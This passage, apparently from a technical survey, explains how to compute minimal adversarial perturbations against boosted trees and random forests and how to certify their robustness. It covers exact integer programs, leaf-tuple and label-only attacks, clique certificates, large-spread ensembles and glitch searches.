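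None of these tests involved an attacker, and the value cannot stand in for one that did. The condition uses only the probabilities of the feature values that the input already has. An evasion attack depends on the values the attacker could switch to. Consider two filters that assume equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, and a message with two features, each of which can be A, B or C. Both features of the message are A. The probabilities are the same for the two features:

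| Value | Filter 1: spam | Filter 1: legitimate | Filter 2: spam | Filter 2: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Both filters give odds of 9 to 1 that the message is spam, and both predictions have a robustness value of about 0.22. However, a spammer can get past filter 2 by changing one feature to C. The odds without that feature are 3, and C multiplies them by 1/30, which lowers them to 0.1. The best single change against filter 1 leaves the odds at 1.5, so the spammer has to change both features.

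## An exact search for the smallest change that fools a boosted tree

In a tree ensemble, the effect of one edit depends on the values of the other features, so sorting the possible edits does not find the smallest change that fools the classifier. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this makes the problem hard in general, then showed how to solve it exactly for ensembles of practical size. They used the method to compare trees with other classifiers and found that the trees were the easiest to fool.

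### Why the problem is hard

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", where a term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true, and no known method does this quickly for every formula.

Each clause can become a small tree. For the clause "a or b or c", the tree tests a first and gives 1 if a is true. Otherwise it tests b, then c, and it gives 0 only if all three are false. The ensemble adds up the trees and predicts the positive class only if the total equals the number of trees, which happens when every clause is true. Take this formula:

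$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor c) \land (a \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c).$$

With all three variables false, the first tree gives 0 and the other two each give 1. The total is 2, so the prediction is negative. Setting a to true satisfies the first clause but makes the second false, so the total stays at 2. Setting b to true satisfies all three clauses and changes the prediction to positive.

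The same construction works for any formula. If setting every variable to false satisfies the formula, it has a solution. Otherwise the ensemble labels the all-false input negative, and some other input gets a positive label exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to decide whether an attacker can fool a tree ensemble would therefore also solve 3-SAT. Since a proposed adversarial input is easy to check by running the trees on it, the decision problem is NP-complete.

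The difficulty comes from combining many trees, and keeping them shallow does not remove it, since the trees in the proof are only three tests deep. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that for a single tree, an evaluator can measure the distance to every leaf with a different label and take the nearest, in time proportional to the size of the tree. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, so a particular bank's fraud model may still be easy to attack.

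### Writing the search as an integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs, so Kantchelian and colleagues translated the search into one. The translation needs three kinds of variable:

- $x'_i$ is the new value of feature $i$.
- $p_k$ is 1 if the new input passes test $k$, which has the form $x'_i < t_k$, and 0 if it does not. Trees that contain the same test share one variable.
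- $\ell_j$ is 1 if the new input ends at leaf $j$, and 0 otherwise.

The constraints then make these variables behave like the trees. If feature $i$ can range from $m_i$ to $M_i$, the following pair of inequalities ties each test to the feature's value:

$$t_k(1-p_k) + m_i\,p_k \;\le\; x'_i \;\le\; (t_k - \eta)\,p_k + M_i(1-p_k).$$

Here $\eta$ is a tiny positive number that keeps the value strictly below the threshold. When $p_k = 1$, the inequalities reduce to $m_i \le x'_i \le t_k - \eta$. When $p_k = 0$, they reduce to $t_k \le x'_i \le M_i$.

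The next constraints tie the leaf variables to the tests. If the path to leaf $j$ takes the "yes" branch at test $k$, then $\ell_j \le p_k$. If it takes the "no" branch, then $\ell_j \le 1 - p_k$. The leaf variables of each tree must add up to 1. Once the test variables are fixed, only one leaf in each tree satisfies every condition on its path, so its variable must equal 1.

The last constraint flips the label. For an input that the ensemble labels negative, with $v_j$ for the value of leaf $j$, it is

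$$\sum_j v_j\,\ell_j \ge 0,$$

where Kantchelian and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as positive.

The solver minimises the distance between $x$ and $x'$. For $L_1$, each feature gets a variable $b_i$ with $-b_i \le x'_i - x_i \le b_i$, and the objective is the sum of the $b_i$. For $L_0$, each $b_i$ is 0 or 1, and a value of 1 lets the feature take any value in its range, so the sum counts the changed features. For $L_\infty$, the objective is one extra variable that must be at least as large as every $b_i$. For $L_2$, the objective is the sum of the squared $b_i$, which makes the program quadratic and harder to solve.

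The program grows in proportion to the number of leaves in the ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues' formula gives at most 32,568 variables and 111,569 constraints for 1,000 trees with four levels of tests and 784 features. An evaluator can also add linear constraints on which inputs are possible, for example that a feature must stay fixed or that a minimum cannot exceed a mean.

Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an easy problem whose optimum is never higher than the true minimum. It then picks a variable, tries it as 0 and as 1, and solves the two smaller problems in the same way. It discards any branch whose fractional optimum is worse than the best valid solution found so far. When no branches are left, that solution is the minimal adversarial perturbation. One run therefore gives both an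 attack and a certificate that no smaller perturbation works, because the upper and lower bounds meet.

The fractional problem alone gives a poor estimate of the smallest change. On boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, Chen and colleagues found that its average lower bound was 0.016 in $L_\infty$, while the true average was 0.057. The solver has to split many variables to close that gap, which is why the running time varies so much. In Kantchelian and colleagues' experiments, it took between a few seconds and 30 minutes per image.

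### An example with four leaves

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the program with four leaves, whose values are −2, 1, −1 and 2, and an input at $(x_0, x_1) = (0, 3)$. Suppose the leaves belong to one tree, which first tests whether $x_1 < 2$. If so, it then tests whether $x_0 < 1$. If not, it tests whether $x_0 < 4$.

| Leaf | Region | Value | $L_0$ distance from (0, 3) | $L_1$ distance from (0, 3) |
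|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $x_1 < 2$, $x_0 < 1$ | −2 | 1 | just over 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | $x_1 < 2$, $x_0 \ge 1$ | 1 | 2 | just over 2 |
| $\ell_3$ | $x_1 \ge 2$, $x_0 < 4$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\ell_4$ | $x_1 \ge 2$, $x_0 \ge 4$ | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The input starts in the third leaf with a score of −1. The constraint that flips the label is

$$-2\ell_1 + \ell_2 - \ell_3 + 2\ell_4 \ge 0.$$

Exactly one of the four variables equals 1, so only the second and fourth leaves satisfy the constraint. Under $L_0$ the solver chooses the fourth leaf, because raising $x_0$ to 4 changes only one feature, giving an optimum of 1. Under $L_1$ it chooses the second leaf, because moving both features by about 1 gives a total change of about 2, half that of moving $x_0$ by 4. An attack that is optimal under one distance can therefore be far from optimal under another.

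A solver is unnecessary for four leaves, but 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each have $16^{1000}$ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because the leaves' regions do not overlap, and the constraints let the solver rule these out many at a time.

### Symbolic prediction

Kantchelian and colleagues also needed many adversarial images for adversarial boosting, which adds such images to the training set in every boosting round. Even a few minutes per image would have been too slow, so they wrote an approximate attack. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that raises the score most, until it has used up the perturbation budget.

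To find the best feature to change, Kantchelian and colleagues use a technique they call symbolic prediction, which computes the effect of every single-feature change in one pass through the ensemble. Changing one feature can affect a tree only if the tree tests that feature on the path the input already takes. So the algorithm follows this path through each tree and checks, at each test, whether changing the feature would switch the branch. If it would, the algorithm follows the other branch to its leaf and records the difference between the two leaf values under that feature. It then adds up each feature's differences over all trees. Changing each feature in turn and rerunning the whole ensemble would take much more work, about 3.1 million tests for every step size with 784 features, 1,000 trees and four tests per path.

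In an early version of the paper, the work per pass is proportional to $KJ^2 + n$ for $K$ trees of depth $J$ and $n$ features, or about 17,000 operations in this case. The attack in that version tries 18 step sizes, from 1/256 to 1 in each direction, and finds a good adversarial image in less than a second.

The attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change because it evaluates changes to one feature at a time. In the four-leaf example, lowering $x_1$ reduces the score from −1 to −2, so the attack raises $x_0$ to 4. This flips the label, but the change is about twice the $L_1$ minimum. If the fourth leaf had a value of −1 instead of 2, no single change would raise the score and the attack would fail. Changing both features would still flip the label, and the exact program would find that pair of changes. A failed one-feature search is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even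 though the search was designed for trees.

### Boosted trees against seven other models

The experiment used handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The training set had 11,876 images and the test set had 1,990. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues measured robustness on 100 test images that every model classified correctly.

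They compared eight models. Three were tree ensembles: ordinary boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth at most four), a random forest, and boosted trees hardened by adversarial boosting. Two were logistic regressions, one penalizing the absolute values of its weights ($L_1$) and the other their squares ($L_2$). The sixth was a polytope machine, which scores each class by the largest output among 30 linear classifiers. The last two were a kernel machine, which scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, and a neural network with three hidden layers.

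The ordinary boosted trees misclassified five test images (0.25%) and the random forest misclassified four (0.20%). The other nonlinear models were about as accurate, and the linear models were much less accurate. These error rates are slightly optimistic because Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings to minimise its error on the same test images.

Despite their accuracy, the ordinary boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest models to fool under every distance. In the early version of the paper, which had no random forest, changing 8 of the 784 pixels was enough to fool boosted trees on the median image. Fooling the polytope machine took about twice as many. The kernel machine appeared to be the hardest to fool. Among the linear models, the one with the $L_1$ penalty was easier to fool than the one with the $L_2$ penalty, because the $L_1$ penalty concentrates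 the weight on a few pixels. Large individual weights had also made the maximum entropy spam filter easier to beat.

### How far to trust the ranking

Kantchelian and colleagues measured the models in two ways. One used an integer program, which gave exact minima for the trees, the linear models and the polytope machine. The early version was an exception for $L_2$, where the quadratic program reached its one-hour limit every time on boosted trees and the polytope machine. The ranking among these models is therefore sound for this task.

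For the neural network and the kernel machine, they had no exact method and used projected gradient descent, which gives only upper bounds on the smallest change. They did not attempt $L_0$ for these two models, so the comparison with them covers three distances. A better attack could only have lowered these two models' figures, so the comparison favours them. Kantchelian's thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, describes the polytope machine as about as resistant as the neural network. Since the network's figures may be too high and the polytope machine's are exact, the polytope machine may well have been more resistant.

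How much an upper bound overstates robustness depends on the model and the attack. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, computed exact minima for a neural network with fewer than 100 hidden units, trained on all ten MNIST digits. In the 38 of 90 $L_\infty$ runs that finished, a strong gradient attack had found changes averaging 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. For some images, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result. If the 2016 attack was about as good, its figures for the neural network were only somewhat too high. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied exact search to networks with more than 100,000 units, so a repeat of the 2016 comparison would not need gradient attacks for the neural network.

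Upper bounds can be much looser on trees. Chen and colleagues ran the exact program on boosted trees for nine tasks and compared it with a decision-based attack from Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. These are some of their averages in $L_\infty$:

| Task | Exact minimum | Decision-based attack | Exact solving time per input |
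|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.012 seconds |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.061 seconds |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 23 seconds |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 47 seconds |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 68 minutes |

The attack made boosted trees look 2.7 times as robust as they were on the 2016 task, and about 35 times as robust as they were on web spam. The solving times also show why researchers later looked for faster searches.

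This looseness can hide a difference between trees and networks when an evaluator uses the same attack on both. In its longest runs on MNIST, the attack by Cheng and colleagues needed an average $L_2$ change of 1.011 to fool a convolutional neural network. *BOSH* (2019) reports 0.952 for the same attack on their boosted trees, so the two models look about equally robust. With a better search, the average for the trees fell to 0.722. *BOSH* reports smaller gains against neural networks and attributes the difference to tree boundaries having more local minima, where a search gets stuck because every small move makes the result worse. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it agrees with the 2016 ranking.

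The kernel machine's top ranking also has some later support. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found kernel machines consistently more robust on images than neural networks trained in the standard way, sometimes by 40 percentage points or more. They also ran attacks that don't use gradients, to check for gradient masking, but did not test trees.

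### Whether it holds beyond images

The reviewers at ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, had a different objection, that all the evidence came from MNIST. One reviewer suspected that boosted trees were easy to fool because they used only a few of the 784 pixels, and thought it unclear whether the result would hold for a table with few columns that all matter about equally.

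The exact minima from Chen and colleagues vary widely between tasks. The average for breast cancer is more than 270 times the average for web spam. The ensembles differ in size as well as in data, and the distances depend on how the features are scaled, so we can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributes to the gap. The figures also cover only boosted trees. But the variation is large enough that the result for one pair of digits can't be treated as typical of boosted trees.

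Comparisons of model families on tabular data do not reproduce the 2016 ranking. Djilani and colleagues attacked models for tabular data under feature constraints and fooled most of them easily. Excluding the foundation models, the most robust model (STG) and the least robust (TabNet) were both neural networks. These results come from attacks, so they may overstate the robustness of any model on which the attack worked badly.

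The strongest counterexample uses the exact program itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks to detect attacks in records of network traffic. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of the packets they send, but not the server's replies. Zaro set an $L_\infty$ budget on a standardised logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double the value of a typical feature, and 0.5 lets them multiply it by about five.

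With the budget fixed, the solver does not have to find the smallest change. It only has to decide whether any change within the budget works, which *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes is potentially much easier. If no solution exists, the prediction has a certificate. The table gives the percentage of malicious traffic records that each model still detected, with each detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic:

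| Model | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | at least 99.8 | at least 98.8 | certificate |
| Boosted trees | at least 100.0 (rounded) | at least 99.3 | certificate |
| Transformer network | at most 94.6 | at most 66.7 | best attack found |
| Convolutional network | at most 90.9 | at most 18.7 | best attack found |

The bounds here again favour the networks, but the trees still rank higher. Their ranking on these records is therefore more reliable than in the 2016 experiment.

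Zaro did not expect the trees to do so well and suggests they did because many of the trees' tests use features the attacker cannot change. In the MNIST experiment, the attacker could change every pixel. Zaro did not verify this explanation, but running the same program with all 82 features free to change would show how much of the trees' robustness comes from the restrictions on the attacker.

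## Faster attacks and proofs of robustness for large tree ensembles

The exact solver took an average of 68 minutes per input on the particle-physics task. At that rate, 500 test inputs would take more than three weeks, so evaluators of large ensembles often settle for an upper bound from an attack and a lower bound from a certificate. Methods that use the trees' structure bring these bounds much closer together than methods that use only the model's outputs.

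### Why label-only attacks stall

HopSkipJump and SignOPT are decision-based attacks, so they use only the labels that the model returns. HopSkipJump starts from any input with the wrong label and repeatedly halves the gap to the original input until it finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary. It then queries the model on many copies of this point, each with a small random change. Comparing the changes that keep the wrong label with those that lose it shows roughly which way the boundary faces. The attack steps away from the boundary in that direction and repeats the halving search towards the original input, and the new point is closer than the last if the boundary is slanted relative to the line between the previous point and the original.

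SignOPT, a successor to the attack by Cheng and colleagues, instead searches for the direction in which the label flips at the shortest distance from the original input. It tries small random changes to the direction, uses one query per change to check whether the distance gets shorter, and then turns the way that shortened it on average. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) reports that HopSkipJump uses 100 to 632 queries per step and SignOPT uses 200.

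Both attacks rely on small moves to find the way to a closer point. This works on a smooth boundary, but the boundary of a tree ensemble consists of flat faces that meet at right angles. Consider an input at $(0, 0)$ and two trees:

- Tree A gives +2 if $x_1 \ge 6$. Otherwise it gives +2 if $x_2 \ge 3$ and −2 if not.
- Tree B gives +1 if $x_2 \ge 5$ and −1 otherwise.

The original input has a score of −3. If an attack has reached $(6, 0)$, where the score is +1, HopSkipJump's small changes keep the positive label only when $x_1$ is at least 6. The attack therefore steps to the right, and the halving brings it back to $(6, 0)$. SignOPT also stays there, because every small turn lengthens the path to the face at $x_1 = 6$, and it would have to turn by more than 30 degrees before the distance fell below 6. Both attacks miss $(0, 3)$, which also has a positive score and is only half as far from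 the original input.

### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues' leaf-tuple attack searches over leaf tuples instead of points. A leaf tuple lists the leaf that an input reaches in each tree, and it determines the ensemble's score. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, and the inputs that share a leaf tuple fill the overlap of its boxes. The point in the overlap nearest to the original input is easy to find, because each feature keeps its original value if the overlap allows it and otherwise moves to the nearest allowed value.

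The attack starts from a random input with the wrong label, moves it closer by halving, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the trees whose boxes stop the point from moving closer to the original. Only a new leaf in one of these trees can shorten the distance.
2. For each such tree, take the overlap of all the other trees' boxes and list the tree's other leaves that reach into it. Swapping in any of these leaves gives a combination that some real input produces.
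3. Update the score for each swap by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new one's. Discard the swaps that restore the original label.
4. Move to the remaining combination that lies closest to the original, and stop if none is closer than the current one.

At $(6, 0)$ in the example, the point can't move closer to the original input without leaving its current leaf in tree A. One of the tree's other leaves covers $x_1 < 6$ and $x_2 < 3$, and moving there would return the score to −3. The other covers $x_1 < 6$ and $x_2 \ge 3$ and keeps the score at +1. Its nearest point to the original input is $(0, 3)$, so the attack moves there in one step and finds the true minimum. A search that changes one feature at a time would have stayed at $(6, 0)$, because lowering $x_1$ alone restores the negative label.

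Zhang and colleagues estimate that each step of the attack takes only about as much computation as running the model once. On the ten MNIST digits, the attack took about 159 steps and considered an average of 368 combinations per step.

They also tried two simpler searches. Changing one feature at a time was slightly faster but left an average $L_2$ change of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-tuple attack. Allowing a move to any leaf of any tree, even if it pushed the input out of other trees' leaves, reduced the average to 0.081 but took more than 20 times as long. This comparison left out the 20 starting points and the random nudges that the full attack uses to escape dead ends. Even with these, the full attack can miss a better input that requires several trees to change leaves at once.

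### How close the attacks get

The main comparison also includes the Cube attack, which Andriushchenko and Hein designed for boosted trees. Cube uses the model's scores but not its trees. In each round, it picks a random set of features and moves each to the top or bottom of the range that the budget allows. It keeps the result if the score moves towards the wrong class. These large changes cross thresholds that small ones never reach. However, Cube only tries the two ends of each feature's range and the original value, so if the budget is 0.1 and only an increase between 0.05 and 0.08 fools the model, Cube cannot find it. Andriushchenko and Hein think such cases are rare when the budget is small.

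Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on boosted trees for the ten digits, with 200 trees per class and pixel brightness from 0 to 1:

| Method | What it uses | Average $L_\infty$ change | Multiple of the minimum | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | trees | 0.014 | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf-tuple | trees | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | scores | 0.056 | 4.00 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0.117 | 8.36 | 1.8 or 28.7 |
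| SignOPT | labels | 0.195 | 13.93 | 3.70 |

HopSkipJump's running time fluctuated, and Zhang and colleagues report both figures. The multiples are approximate because the exact average covers only 50 images, while the other averages cover 500.

The leaf-tuple attack did better on most other tasks. On web spam, it overstated the minimum by only 25%, while the attack by Cheng and colleagues had overstated it by a factor of about 35. On the particle-physics task, its average matched the exact average to three decimal places, and it took 0.036 seconds per input instead of 52 minutes. On random forests, its average $L_2$ change was within 7% of the minimum for all nine datasets.

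A weak attack can also hide differences between models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the digit test on boosted trees trained to resist attack. With the exact solver, the smallest change that fools these trees is about 19 times as large as the one that fools ordinary trees. The ratio is 10 with the leaf-tuple attack, about 5 with Cube and only 2.6 with SignOPT. An evaluator who used SignOPT would miss most of the improvement.

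The leaf-tuple attack requires access to the model's trees, which a bank testing its own fraud model has but a fraudster usually does not. The HopSkipJump and SignOPT results are a better guide to what an outsider who sees only the model's predicted labels could do, although a stronger label-only attack may exist.

### Reusing what earlier attacks found

An evaluator usually attacks thousands of inputs to the same model. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that these attacks tend to change the same few features. When they generated 10,000 adversarial inputs for each of the MNIST and web spam datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the inputs.

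The method attacks up to five batches of 100 inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It first selects the 5% of features that change most often, then expands this set to at most 40% if a statistical test suggests that the set misses too many attacks. For every later input, it fixes all other features. The result of any test on a fixed feature is known in advance, so the method can delete that test and the branch the input cannot reach. For example, if a tree tests whether a customer is over 50 and the customer's age is fixed at 55, only the "yes" branch remains. The search then runs on the smaller trees.

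Any attack that works on the pruned trees also works on the full model, because the fixed features send the input down the same branches in both. A failed search of the pruned trees doesn't prove that no attack exists, since an attack might need to change one of the fixed features. Cascioli and colleagues therefore also tested a mixed version that runs the full search whenever the pruned one fails or exceeds a short time limit.

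They tested both versions on ten datasets, with boosted trees and random forests. They ran each version with the exact program and with Veritas, a faster approximate search over combinations of leaves. The pruned search alone was 1.6 to 35.9 times as fast as the full search, and 7.7 times as fast on average. On 6.4% of inputs on average, and 11.8% at most, it missed attacks that the full search found. An evaluator who relied on it would count those inputs as robust and overstate robust accuracy by about six percentage points on average.

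The mixed version avoids this error but saves less time. Its speedups ranged from none to 7.2 times and averaged 2.8 times. It fell back on the full search for about 8% of inputs to boosted trees and 22% of inputs to random forests, which were harder to attack. On six of the ten datasets, the exact program could not process 10,000 inputs to a random forest in six hours.

### Adding up the worst leaves

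Faster attacks improve only the upper bound. The simplest certificate for trees, from Andriushchenko and Hein, treats each tree separately. For a positive prediction, it finds all the leaves that an input within the budget could reach in each tree, takes the lowest value, and adds these values up:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \sum_{k} T_k(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{k} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} T_k(x+\delta).$$

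If the right side is positive, no change within the budget can make the score negative. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of leaves. For a negative prediction, the same method uses the highest leaf values.

If the worst reachable leaves of two trees are −0.4 and +0.6, the score cannot fall below +0.2, so the positive prediction is safe. If they are −0.4 and +0.3, the sum is −0.1 and the method cannot certify the prediction. An attack may still be impossible, because there may be no input that reaches both leaves.

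Suppose $x_1$ is 0.50 and the budget is 0.1. The first tree gives −0.4 if $x_1$ is below 0.45 and +0.5 otherwise. The second gives +0.3 if $x_1$ is at least 0.55 and +0.7 otherwise. No value of $x_1$ is both below 0.45 and at least 0.55, so only three scores are possible:

| Value of $x_1$ | First tree | Second tree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to just under 0.45 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.45 to just under 0.55 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
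| 0.55 to 0.60 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

The score never falls below +0.3, so the prediction is robust even though the sum of the worst leaves is negative.

How far the certificate falls below the exact robust accuracy depends on the model. Andriushchenko and Hein compared the two for ordinary boosted trees. On a dataset of RNA sequences, the exact robust accuracy was 62.4%, and the certificate covered 52.9% of inputs. On MNIST 2s and 6s with a budget of 0.3, the exact figure was 10.4%, and the certificate covered no inputs. For trees they had trained to make this certificate succeed, the figures on the same digits were 96.2% and 95.9%. A low certified figure for an ordinary ensemble may therefore result from a weak proof rather than a weak model.

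### Excluding impossible combinations

The trees in the example are stumps, and for stumps Andriushchenko and Hein have an exact certificate under $L_\infty$. It groups the stumps by the feature they test, so that all the stumps in a group see the same value:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} f(x+\delta) = \sum_{i} \min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \sum_{s \in S_i} T_s(x_i+\delta_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of stumps that test feature $i$. The inner sum changes only at thresholds, so it is enough to try one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds within the budget. In the example, this gives the three rows of the table and the correct minimum of +0.3. The groups can then be added up because $L_\infty$ lets every feature move independently. Sorting the thresholds takes most of the time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of stumps.

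This grouping fails for deeper trees, because one leaf may depend on several features. The clique method of Chen and colleagues instead checks which leaves are compatible. It builds a graph whose nodes are the leaves that an input within the budget can reach, and links two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all of them share at least one point. A single input can therefore reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when all of them are linked to one another, forming a clique. The lowest score an attacker can reach is the lowest total value of any such clique.

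Checking every clique in a large ensemble would take too long, so the method splits the trees into small groups, lists the possible combinations of leaves within each group, and treats each combination as a leaf of one larger tree. It can then combine these larger trees in the same way. Whenever it stops, it adds up the worst value from each remaining group. This sum is the earlier simple certificate when each group has one tree, and it is exact when all the trees are in one group. Repeating the calculation for different budgets gives a lower bound on the minimal adversarial perturbation.

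Zhang and colleagues put these lower bounds next to the exact minima and their own attack. All figures are averages in $L_\infty$ for ordinary boosted trees, with features scaled from 0 to 1:

| Task | Trees and depth | Clique lower bound | Exact minimum | Leaf-tuple upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, depth 6 | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000, depth 4 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 |
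| Forest cover type | 160, depth 8 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Web spam | 100, depth 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300, depth 8 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

For HIGGS, computing both bounds took about 13 seconds per input and put the average minimum between 0.002 and 0.004. This may be precise enough to compare two models that differ widely, and the evaluator can reserve the exact solver for the inputs where the answer matters. On web spam, the bounds are a factor of five apart, so they are much less informative.

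Certificates for other distances are looser. On the ten digits, the clique method's lower bound in $L_1$ averaged 0.013, while the true average was 0.207. In $L_2$ the bound also averaged 0.013, while the true average was 0.043.

### Training ensembles that are easy to certify

A developer who is free to retrain the model can avoid incompatible leaves altogether. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) propose large-spread ensembles, in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than twice the budget apart. A change within the budget can then push a feature across thresholds in at most one tree. The two trees in the earlier example break this rule because their thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.1 apart and must be more than 0.2 apart.

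A change to any one feature can affect at most one tree, so an attacker can always reach the worst leaf in every tree at once. Under $L_\infty$, summing the values of these leaves therefore gives the exact worst-case output, and the check takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble.

Under $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$, the attacker has one total budget to divide among the trees. Reaching a leaf takes a change of a certain size and shifts the score by a certain amount. Choosing the best leaves is a knapsack problem, like choosing word edits in the spam filter, where some edits use more of the budget than others. Calzavara and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. They solve it with the kind of table that Dalvi and colleagues used for spam. Each entry holds the largest score shift that the attacker can get from the first few trees within a given budget,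 choosing at most one new leaf per tree. The prediction is robust if the largest shift within the full budget is too small to flip the label. Under $L_0$ the sizes of the changes are whole numbers, so the table stays small. For $L_1$ and $L_2$, the method first rounds the sizes to a chosen precision, which may raise false alarms but never misses an attack.

To train such an ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting, so that it skips any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree. They tested it on two image tasks and web spam. Under $L_\infty$, the restricted models were as accurate as ordinary ones. Under $L_0$, an attacker can move a feature any distance, so no two trees may share a feature. This restriction lowered accuracy on web spam from 99% to 96%.

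Certification was much faster for large-spread ensembles on two of the three tasks. Certifying 500 web spam inputs took 4 seconds for a large-spread ensemble, while SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 2,142 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. With a limit of 10 seconds per input, SILVA could only narrow the robust accuracy of the best ordinary web spam model to between 61% and 97%, while the large-spread model's exact robust accuracy was 96%. On MNIST, SILVA was just as fast or faster.

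These $L_\infty$ budgets were small, at most 0.03 on features that run from 0 to 1. With the budget of 0.3 that Andriushchenko and Hein used for digits, thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could test any one pixel. The method therefore suits small budgets best. It also cannot certify an ordinary model already in use.

### Turning a random forest into a circuit

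Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert a random forest into a logical circuit and use it to find the fewest features that an attacker must change. Each tree in their forests votes for a class, and the circuit counts the votes by sorting them. A component that receives two votes, $a$ and $b$, outputs "a or b" first and "a and b" second, which puts a yes ahead of a no. Enough of these components put all the yes votes first. With eight trees, at least half have voted for the class exactly when the fourth output is yes.

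Ji and Darwiche use a suitable form of this circuit to derive a formula for why a particular decision holds. Suppose an applicant gets a loan because they have "a high income and (no past default or a guarantor)". An attacker can break an "and" by breaking whichever side needs fewer changes. They must break both sides of an "or", and the numbers of changes add up because the sides share no features. Breaking the "or" here takes two changes, but changing the income takes only one, so the minimum in $L_0$ is 1. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the formula, and a further algorithm lists every shortest way to flip the decision.

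The published examples include forests of 15 to 100 trees of depth four. For a forest with 100 trees, seven features and five classes, building the basic circuit took 7 seconds, compared with 55 minutes for an earlier method. The circuit form needed to measure robustness takes more computation to build, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on how much more.

### Searching the whole model for glitches

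Certificates cover only particular test inputs. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) search the whole input space for glitches, which are places where the output jumps one way and then back as a single feature rises slightly. For example, a lender's model has a glitch if, among three otherwise identical applicants, it approves the one who earns 3,000 euros a month, refuses the one who earns 3,050, and approves the one who earns 3,100.

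For three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x$ in the middle, the magnitude of the glitch is

$$\frac{\min\big(|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\; |f(x)-f(x^+)|\big)}{x^+_i - x^-_i}.$$

If the output goes from 0.6 to 0.4 and back to 0.7 while the feature rises by 0.01, the magnitude is 0.2 divided by 0.01, or 20. Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a breast cancer model, in which the predicted risk fell briefly and then recovered as a measure of cell deformity rose. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

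Glitches are also more specific than ordinary adversarial inputs. On one public model, Chandra and colleagues found nearby inputs with a different label for 258 of 2,200 test inputs. For 35 of these, nearby training data contained both labels, so the change of label may have been correct. The same search found only 34 glitches. Chandra and colleagues contrast glitches with sensitivity, which researchers also verify for tree ensembles. A model is sensitive to a chosen set of features if changing them, by any amount, can change a decision.

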